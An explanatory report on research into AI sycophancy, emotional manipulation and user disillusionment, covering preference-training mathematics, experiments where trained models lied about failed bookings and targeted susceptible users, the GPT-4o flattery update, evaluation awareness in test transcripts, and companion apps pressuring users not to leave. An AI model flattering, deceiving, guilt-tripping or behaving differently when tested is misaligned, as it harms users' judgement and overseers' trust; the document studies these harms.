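# How AI Systems Manipulate, Attach and Disappoint Their Users: The Evidence

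## What manipulation, machine empathy and disillusionment mean

People talk to chatbots about their marriages, health and loneliness, and companies and public bodies use software to decide who gets a benefit, a grade or a demand for repayment. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have begun to study how these uses go wrong. Some of their work is about systems that manipulate their users, and some is about systems that seem to care about a person while failing that person's interests. The rest is about how people react when a system turns out to be less than it appeared, often with distrust and sometimes with grief.

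A single short exchange can contain all of this. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her partner goes quiet for a day whenever she sees her friends, and asks whether he is manipulative. The chatbot replies that this is a classic sign of a manipulative person, that she is right to feel hurt, and that she deserves someone who is glad she has friends. It offers to draft a message telling him so. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found some like this, in which it labelled third parties "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted doing so.

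The chatbot may be right about the partner, since some people who sulk are controlling. But it has only two sentences to judge from, and a confident diagnosis can change her beliefs about him without giving her better reasons for them. The sympathy may comfort her without helping her, if she needed to talk to him or to a friend who knows them both. She may be disappointed a week later, when she pastes in his account of the same evening and the chatbot takes his side.

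### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Rational persuasion informs that judgement by offering reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. A persuasive reply to the woman would have described how a controlling partner's behaviour tends to differ from a hurt partner's, and left her to compare.

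Coercion limits a person's options without interfering with her judgement. According to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the coercer leaves her only one course of action that makes sense. An app that threatened to publish a user's messages unless she kept paying would be coercing her. Deception creates a false belief, as a chatbot would if it claimed to have counselled thousands of couples. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation among several. Manipulation can also work through true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes.

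Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser and colleagues think it does, because a person who notices an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though both are very hard to miss. Susser and colleagues would answer that these are mostly failed attempts at hiding. That answer fits companion apps badly, because an app that pleads with a user not to log off does so openly. The plea may still work by making her feel guilty, and the definition used here counts it as manipulation. This wider definition makes it harder to say where manipulation ends. Graphic warnings about smoking, for example, appeal to fear and may add no new information, but few people would call them manipulative.

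*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Any attempt to bypass someone's reasoning causes process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. If the woman dismisses the diagnosis, she has suffered only process harm. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, focus mainly on outcomes.

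All of this could happen without anyone at the company wanting to manipulate her. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a system can pick up the behaviour on its own. It can imitate manipulative writing, which is common in novels and on the internet. Or its developers can reward it for approval, clicks or viewing time, which manipulation may happen to increase. The encyclopedia entry gives a simple example, in which an algorithm tries different notifications and screen layouts and keeps whichever hold people longest. It could settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

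Whether to call that manipulation in the full sense is disputed. Some philosophers drop the requirement of intent, others speak of "manipulation-like" influence, and others blame designers for taking too little care. Carroll and colleagues propose a working test: if a system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person when circumstances change, that influence is not just chance. They add that attributing intent to a system does not make its designers less responsible. The definition used here depends on how the influence works, so it applies however the dispute is settled.

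### Feeling understood, and ceasing to

Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for a person feels, regardless of what the system is or does. Researchers measure it by asking users, so a system that feels nothing can still score highly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, for example, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked people each week how connected and understood they felt, and how aware the AI seemed of their thoughts and feelings.

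Empathetic alignment is the match between the care a system expresses and what serves the user's considered interests, meaning those she would stand by after reflection. A questionnaire about feelings cannot measure this match. The woman might give the sympathetic reply the top score and wish a month later that the chatbot had asked her a question instead. A blunt reply sometimes annoys someone but helps. Good care can also leave a person attached, so attachment by itself proves little. The worrying form is emotional dependence, which means needing a system for emotional stability and feeling distress when it is unavailable.

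Disillusionment is the loss of trust or attachment that follows when a system fails to meet the expectations it raised. Some loss of trust is good. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People with more favourable views of AI corrected fewer of the errors, so a little less trust might have improved their work.

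Whether a fall in trust is healthy depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose a user believes that an adviser is right 95 times in 100, when the true figure is 70. If she lowers her estimate to 70, she has made a healthy correction. If one bad mistake lowers it to 30, she has overcorrected and will ignore useful advice. Researchers call one form of this algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs as well or better. (Its opposite, algorithm appreciation, means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm.) A questionnaire would show lower trust in both cases, so the adviser's actual record is needed to tell them apart. Attachment is harder to assess this way, because there is no correct level of grief over a chatbot to compare a user's grief with.

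### The systems, and how many people confide in them

Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots that companies sell as a friend, partner or confidant. They are usually free to start and charge for subscriptions or extras, so companies earn more from users who stay attached. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do many tasks, and some people also turn to them for company or support. Their makers earn money from subscriptions and business customers, and Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI conversations.

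Automated decision systems are software that makes or largely settles decisions about people, such as what benefit they receive, what grade they get or what debt they owe. These systems make money by saving staff time or recovering sums, so a benefits office gains from spending less time talking to people, unlike a companion app, which gains from longer conversations. The person being judged is seldom the customer, and someone who dislikes the result can rarely go to a competitor.

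Figures on the use of chatbots for emotional support vary widely. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT. In the same survey, 10% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the share for support or advice at 20% of adults under 30 and 2% of those over 64. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports 12% for American teenagers.

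Other surveys found much higher rates. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts emotional and social use combined at 27% of American adults who use the internet. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Their question was broader than Pew's, and their respondents had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI, which may have attracted keener users. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). These figures support only a rough estimate of a tenth to a third of adults, with far fewer regular users.

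Most of this happens on products not sold as companions. Of the British adults who had turned to AI in these ways, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% had used AI designed for companionship. Strong attachment is rare by comparison. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is roughly a million of the 700 million weekly users they report.

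### How developers train a chatbot

Developers start training a model by giving it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and having it predict what comes next, a fragment of a word at a time. Whenever it predicts badly, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. After weeks or months, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, whether a recipe, a legal brief or a manipulative letter, but it has no particular tendency yet to be helpful.

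Developers then train the chatbot further on examples of the behaviour they want, and on people's preferences. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. Its score becomes the reward, and the developers adjust the chatbot until it produces replies that score highly. Companies now add other methods, such as training on written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say human feedback is still central.

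Training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it, because the reward depends on how a reply strikes someone at the moment of reading. For example, a rater might compare two answers to the woman's question. One is the warm verdict. The other says that it is hard to tell from a single habit and asks what happens when she raises it with him. If raters tend to prefer the first, the chatbot will learn to write the first, even though the raters have never met the partner and will not find out how things ended.

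To turn a model into a product, the company adds standing instructions, filters and often a memory of past conversations. A companion app can also give its chatbot a name and a personality. Two products built on the same model can therefore treat the same user quite differently.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show what incentives a system has under stated assumptions. For example, it can establish that rewarding long-term engagement creates an incentive to change what users want. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system may still never act on such an incentive because it lacks the data or ability.

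In an audit, researchers send a chatbot prepared messages, or pose as users, and count how often it flatters or pressures them. The resulting rate measures the chatbot's behaviour, but researchers can infer little from it about the effect on users because, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind.

Randomised experiments are the best tool for measuring effects on people. Researchers randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot or a plain one, so the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than luck would produce comes from the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues ran such an experiment for four weeks, with conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday. They also preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data. A researcher who tests 20 outcomes at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one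 to look significant by luck, and could report that one alone. Readers can detect this by comparing the report with the public plan.

Experiments often report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If one group averages 50 on a loneliness scale and the other 46, with a standard deviation of 20 in each, *d* is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2, which counts as small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the lonelier group would have the higher score about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At a *d* of 0.8, which counts as large, the figure is about 71%. The 56% and 71% figures assume that scores follow a bell curve. A small effect can still matter if hundreds of millions of people use the product.

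Experiments can miss serious or rare harms. Researchers can't ethically expose people to serious harm on purpose, and an average can hide the few people who fare badly. A harm that affects one user in a thousand would turn up in about two people in a trial of 2,000. Chat logs are large enough to catch it. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations, so they could describe the severe forms of the problems they were looking for even though these appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But a transcript rarely shows what the user did next or would have done anyway, so the researchers mostly report the potential for harm.

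Case reports from doctors, journalists or court files supply the sequence of events that logs lack. One good case proves that something can happen, but not how often, and the cause often stays in doubt. Bengio and colleagues note that people who are already vulnerable may use chatbots more, so a crisis after heavy use could have begun before it. Court papers also come from parties who want to win. Public inquiries can often compel documents and testimony, which makes them the best source on who knew about a fault and why nobody fixed it. However, they examine one failure after the fact and cannot show how typical it was.

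Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 39% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite. These figures measure public opinion, and many respondents had never used a chatbot. Adults under 30, the group most likely to turn to chatbots for support, were also the most negative, with 49% saying chatbots do more to hurt than help. They may have seen the damage firsthand or read more about it, but an opinion survey cannot settle which.

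## Why training on user approval produces flattery and manipulation

Preference training can produce a chatbot that flatters nearly every time, even when raters like flattery only slightly more than frankness.

### From ratings to replies

The preference model gives each reply a score. Developers fit the scores to people's choices by assuming that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

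chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the logistic function, and statisticians call the assumption the Bradley–Terry model. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. If raters pick reply A over reply B 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the scores must differ by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

A chatbot trained on these scores with no restraint could drift into odd text that the preference model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

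training goal = average score − β × drift

KL divergence measures drift. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its original probability, averaged over the replies the trained chatbot gives. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes drift, so a small β lets the chatbot drift further if doing so raises its scores.

At the best possible mix of replies, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. The difference between two replies' scores must then equal β times the difference between their log ratios, which gives the solution:

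new probability = original probability × exp(score / β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Suppose that before preference training, the chatbot gives the woman who asked whether her partner was manipulative a flattering verdict 20% of the time and a frank reply 80% of the time. Raters prefer the flattering one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, and β is 0.1. Dividing the score difference by 0.1 makes it ten times larger, so the odds of flattery grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. They rise from 0.25 to about 14.4, which means the chatbot now flatters her about 94% of the time.

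This mix scores highest on the training goal. If the frank reply scores zero, the untrained chatbot averages 0.081. At 94% flattery, the average is 0.251 after the penalty for drift. Flattering her every time would score slightly less, 0.245, because going from 94% to 100% adds more penalty than reward.

The 60% might come from six raters in ten who always prefer the flattering reply, in which case training has almost completely disregarded the preferences of the other four. The result also depends heavily on β. With β at 1, the same raters would have raised flattery only to 27%. With β at 0.1, a 51% preference for flattery would have been enough to reach 27%, and a 60% preference for the frank reply would have reduced flattery to below 0.5%.

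Real training is more complicated than this. A chatbot has a vast number of possible replies, and raters reward accuracy and clarity as well as warmth. The preference model learns from a limited number of comparisons and misjudges some replies. Developers combine several rewards and may stop training well short of the optimum. The 94% is therefore not a forecast for any product, but the direction of the change does not depend on these details.

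Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that gentle training increases agreement with a user's false belief when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training.) Under stronger training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can have the same effect even if correcting replies score higher on average. The size of the change depends on how evenly the chatbot's replies were split between agreeing and correcting before training. In the example above, flattery that started at 0.1% of replies would rise only to about 5%.

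They also checked how often real preference models score agreement above correction. For each of many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the top-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where it had scored higher, and made correction more common on the rest. Preference training can therefore also make a chatbot more truthful, and corrections scored higher on most of these questions.

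Some raters may reward agreement with a mistake because the reply feels kinder, even when they know better. Others may share the mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, flattery should be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a rater's state while judging may also bias the comparisons, and proposes an audit to detect this.

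### Approval now and benefit later

The training goal doesn't account for how a reply affects the user later. For many tasks, a user's first impression is still a decent guide to whether the reply helped. For example, a programmer whose code crashes will press thumbs-down within minutes.

A user who asks for advice about her partner rates it before she finds out how it went. Users also reward what they cannot check, such as a confident claim about a drug or a report that a task went well. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed, users tended to rate the potentially disempowering ones more favourably. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred flattering advice.

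More ratings would not close this gap, only measure the 60% more precisely. A company could ask her again after a month, but fewer people would answer, and by then the reply might have changed her mind about her partner. If she had left him on the chatbot's advice, she might approve of that advice because it had persuaded her.

### Singling out the susceptible

Flattery is a mild way of winning approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether the pressure to win approval could also produce lies and targeted manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model directly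 on these ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In the second, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

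Within a few rounds the model had learned to exploit all four. It encouraged the drug use, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. When a booking failed, it either claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and behaved badly only with them. In the main version, those details hinted that the users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still targeted them when the groups differed in some other way instead.

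A small minority of users is enough because the formula above applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt includes whatever the user has revealed about herself. A chatbot gets the most approval by encouraging the users who reward encouragement and giving the others good advice. Paid raters are harder to exploit because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

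The researchers tested two remedies, with disappointing results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried guiding the filter with a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale, and in one version they also trained the original model against the rejected replies. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

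The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. The added safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour. When the researchers had one model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

The users in these experiments were all simulated, and some were unlike real people. For example, those who took up the risky habit always had a good experience with it. Williams and colleagues answer that only a few real users need to reward harm to produce these effects, though they demonstrated this only for therapy. They found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. They also cite a concurrent study in which training on real people's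 ratings taught models to mislead those people. The experiments establish that thumbs-up training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it has done so in a product.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than six months later, a milder version of the problem reached the public. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

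By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

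Thumbs ratings can tip training towards flattery even when they make up a minority of the total reward, as an invented example shows. Suppose the frank reply scores 0.2 points higher on the main reward and the flattering one scores 0.6 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward counts for 10% of the total, the frank reply still scores 0.12 higher overall. At 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher. With β at 0.1 and a starting share of 20%, flattery would fall to 7% at the lower weight and rise to 27% at the higher one.

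Memory may have made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen this effect in some conversations, but had no evidence that it was general. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models with and without personal details about the user. The details made the models more emotionally affirming, but their effect on whether a model kept to its own view depended on the role it was playing.

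Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests. The results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because the comparison relied on thumbs ratings, stated preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and launched the update.

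It afterwards called this the wrong decision. It promised to let problems of personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when the numbers looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. On the training side, it said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, which runs into the difficulty of asking people whose views the chatbot may already have changed. (OpenAI later removed GPT-4o altogether, to the distress of some users.)

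OpenAI's admission that testers had raised doubts is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no figures on how much each of the changes it made together contributed, so the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is only the most likely cause.

### Whether better rewards or written principles solve the problem

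If a bad reward causes flattery, a better one should remove it. Mathematically, the same training that amplifies flattery suppresses it once frank replies score higher. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the example, a penalty of about 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference and return flattery to its pre-training rate of 20%, but no lower.

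The hard part is knowing when to apply it. Developers need a detector that recognises agreement even when a chatbot agrees by leaving things out, and a chatbot under training may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They also need to know that the user is wrong, and while they can look up the answer to a quiz question, they can't look up whether the woman's partner is manipulative.

Another way to avoid relying on human raters is to write down how the chatbot should behave, so that an AI model can judge replies against that text. Anthropic trains Claude towards such a document, which it calls a constitution. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, crowd workers still help to improve its models by selecting the replies they prefer, so Claude's results reflect a mixture of methods.

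Sycophancy scores have improved since GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores from one test of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of its successor, GPT-5. These figures appear to be OpenAI's own. In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

Sycophancy is still more common in conversations about some personal matters. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. The classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A chatbot can seldom be shown to be wrong on these subjects,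 so there is little to check its replies against, whether training relies on raters or a set of principles.

Tests built around factual mistakes miss much of this flattery. Cheng, Yu and colleagues therefore built the ELEPHANT benchmark, which also counts replies that protect a user's self-image too much, and found high rates of such replies in all 11 models they tested. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, published in 2026 by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, covers many behaviours besides flattery. In 48,540 simulated conversations, the ten models tested avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

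The trend over several years is also discouraging. Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models, according to a Russian-language news report of November 2026 by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users. This is hard to reconcile with the improved scores from OpenAI and Anthropic, though part of the explanation may be that different tests count different behaviours as sycophancy.

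A chatbot trained with an AI judge instead of human raters also learns to produce what the judge rates highly, including where the judge is mistaken, as happened with the filters in the booking experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression and concerns tasks more than flattery, but it is the failure the theory would predict.

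Another uncertainty in developers' own test results is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked signs of such recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of how the model would have behaved without that recognition. The 9% figure is less affected by this problem because it comes from real conversations.

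Developers can also overcorrect. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A chatbot that had learned to avoid agreement would fail the woman whenever her suspicions about her partner were correct.

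## Audits of companion apps when users say goodbye

Training on approval explains how a chatbot could learn to keep users from leaving, but it takes an audit to find out whether the apps people download do this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) audited how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. A user who says goodbye has made it clear that she wants to leave, so a reply that keeps her in the chat works against her wishes.

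De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and his team first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, in 11.5% of those on the wellness app Flourish, and in 11.8% of those from an earlier study of loneliness. Goodbyes were more common after longer conversations. The audit therefore concerns only the minority of conversations in which the user says goodbye.

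### What the apps replied

The team tested Flourish and five popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and Chai. In each conversation, a simulated user exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", picked at random from a list. The researchers collected 200 replies per app, opening a new account or conversation each time so that nothing the app remembered could affect the next reply. Two people coded every reply separately, and the team dropped the few on which they disagreed.

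The coders found six tactics. The most common, "premature exit", makes the user feel she is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). "Emotional neglect" implies that her leaving hurts the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). In "emotional pressure to respond", the chatbot demands an answer ("Wait, what? You're just going to leave?"). A fear-of-missing-out hook offers a reward for staying ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). In "coercive restraint", the chatbot writes as if it could physically stop her, for instance by describing itself grabbing her arm. In the least common tactic, the chatbot carries on as though she had never said goodbye.

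PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies and Talkie in 57%. The rate was 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 tries, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%.

Reports of the study give the overall rate of manipulative replies as either 37% or 43%. The 37% matches the counts above, with 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 on the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish's 200 replies, none of them manipulative, would lower the rate to 31%. The 43% appears to come from an earlier version of the paper. The current counts give 43% only if Chai is also left out, which may be a coincidence. Both figures are averages across apps that aren't weighted by number of users, so the study doesn't show that 37% of all goodbyes to companion apps get a manipulative reply.

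### Why people stayed

The team tested how such replies affect people in three preregistered experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a farewell and received, at random, either a plain goodbye or a reply using one of five tactics, in wording taken from the audit. They could end the conversation with a prominent button or continue for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but did not say so beforehand, so the payment gave participants no reason to stay.

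The table gives the averages from this experiment, except for the last column, which comes from the third experiment. In that experiment, 1,137 other people read a single exchange with an invented company's app and rated how likely they would be to quit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
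| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did. The claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14 times" refers to messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out hook. The effect is large (*d* = 1.3), but the multiple makes it look larger than it is because the baseline is close to zero. People who got a plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages, so at least 77% of them sent none. The hook kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer.

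Participants also rated how angry, curious and guilty the reply had made them, and how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity accounted for much of the hook's effect. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after every tactic, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. Three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving, and 43% had answered politely, some even after the chatbot had "grabbed" their arm. Others were less gentle, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol."

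The finding about enjoyment matters most for whether to call this manipulation, since people who stay because they are enjoying themselves have found a product they like. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the finding. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. It also worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a bond with the user. The evidence that feelings explain the effect is still weaker than the evidence for the effect, because the researchers randomised only the messages. A line like "I want to say one more thing" also nearly obliges a polite person to ask what it is.

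### Holding users and driving them away

Replies that used coercive restraint or emotional neglect kept people in the chat about three to four times as long as a plain goodbye did. They also raised the intent to quit by 24 points or more. Readers of those exchanges rated the company's legal liability at 76 out of 100, compared with 58 for a plain goodbye, and were more inclined to say it deserved to be sued.

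The same anger can prolong a conversation and later lead the user to leave the app. A user who writes back "Are you threatening me?" has stayed longer and sent another message, but she may cancel next week. A company that judges its chatbot by minutes and messages will record the longer conversation the same day. Her cancellation would come later, mixed in with cancellations for every other reason. An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran before the GPT-4o update could easily favour the version that loses customers.

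The fear-of-missing-out hook avoids this penalty. It held people longest without significantly raising intent to quit, perceived liability or the wish to warn others. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in the podcast *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. But in his own data, readers rated the hook as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though apparently not by enough to put them off the app. In a later summary, De Freitas adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people when they suspect an intent to manipulate. A company that wanted longer chats without complaints would still do best with the hook. However, these were ratings of an imaginary app, and nobody has shown how many real subscribers cancel because of a clingy goodbye.

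### Whether anyone designed it

A manipulative reply does not show that the app's designers intended to manipulate users. Some replies in the largest category, premature exit, are hardly suspicious, since hosts also say "leaving already?" to their guests. The result does not depend on this category, because without it at least 25% of the replies on the five apps would still contain some other tactic.

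A more serious difficulty is that users, not the companies, may have written some of the characters tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team talked to popular characters displayed on the screen, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A chatbot playing a possessive vampire is following its script when it tries to stop the user from leaving, and the person who chose the vampire may enjoy that. The two highest rates in the audit come from apps of this kind. Replika gives each user a single companion made by the company, so its 31% rate is better evidence about a company's choices.

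A companion app could come to discourage goodbyes for several reasons. The company may have written an instruction to do so. It may have trained the model on engagement, and simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users without anyone asking for it. Or the model may have learned it from fiction, where lovers often plead with each other to stay. All three would produce the same words, so to tell them apart, an auditor would have to run the underlying model without the app's instructions or see the company's internal documents. Flourish shows that a chatbot can let people leave, but it was built for wellness and differs from the other apps in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

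The audit's conversations were also only four exchanges long, so they may not show how a chatbot treats someone who has used it for months. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of real conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika, and estimated how likely each was to respond in a given way when a user was lonely, grieving or in crisis. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, and increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere.

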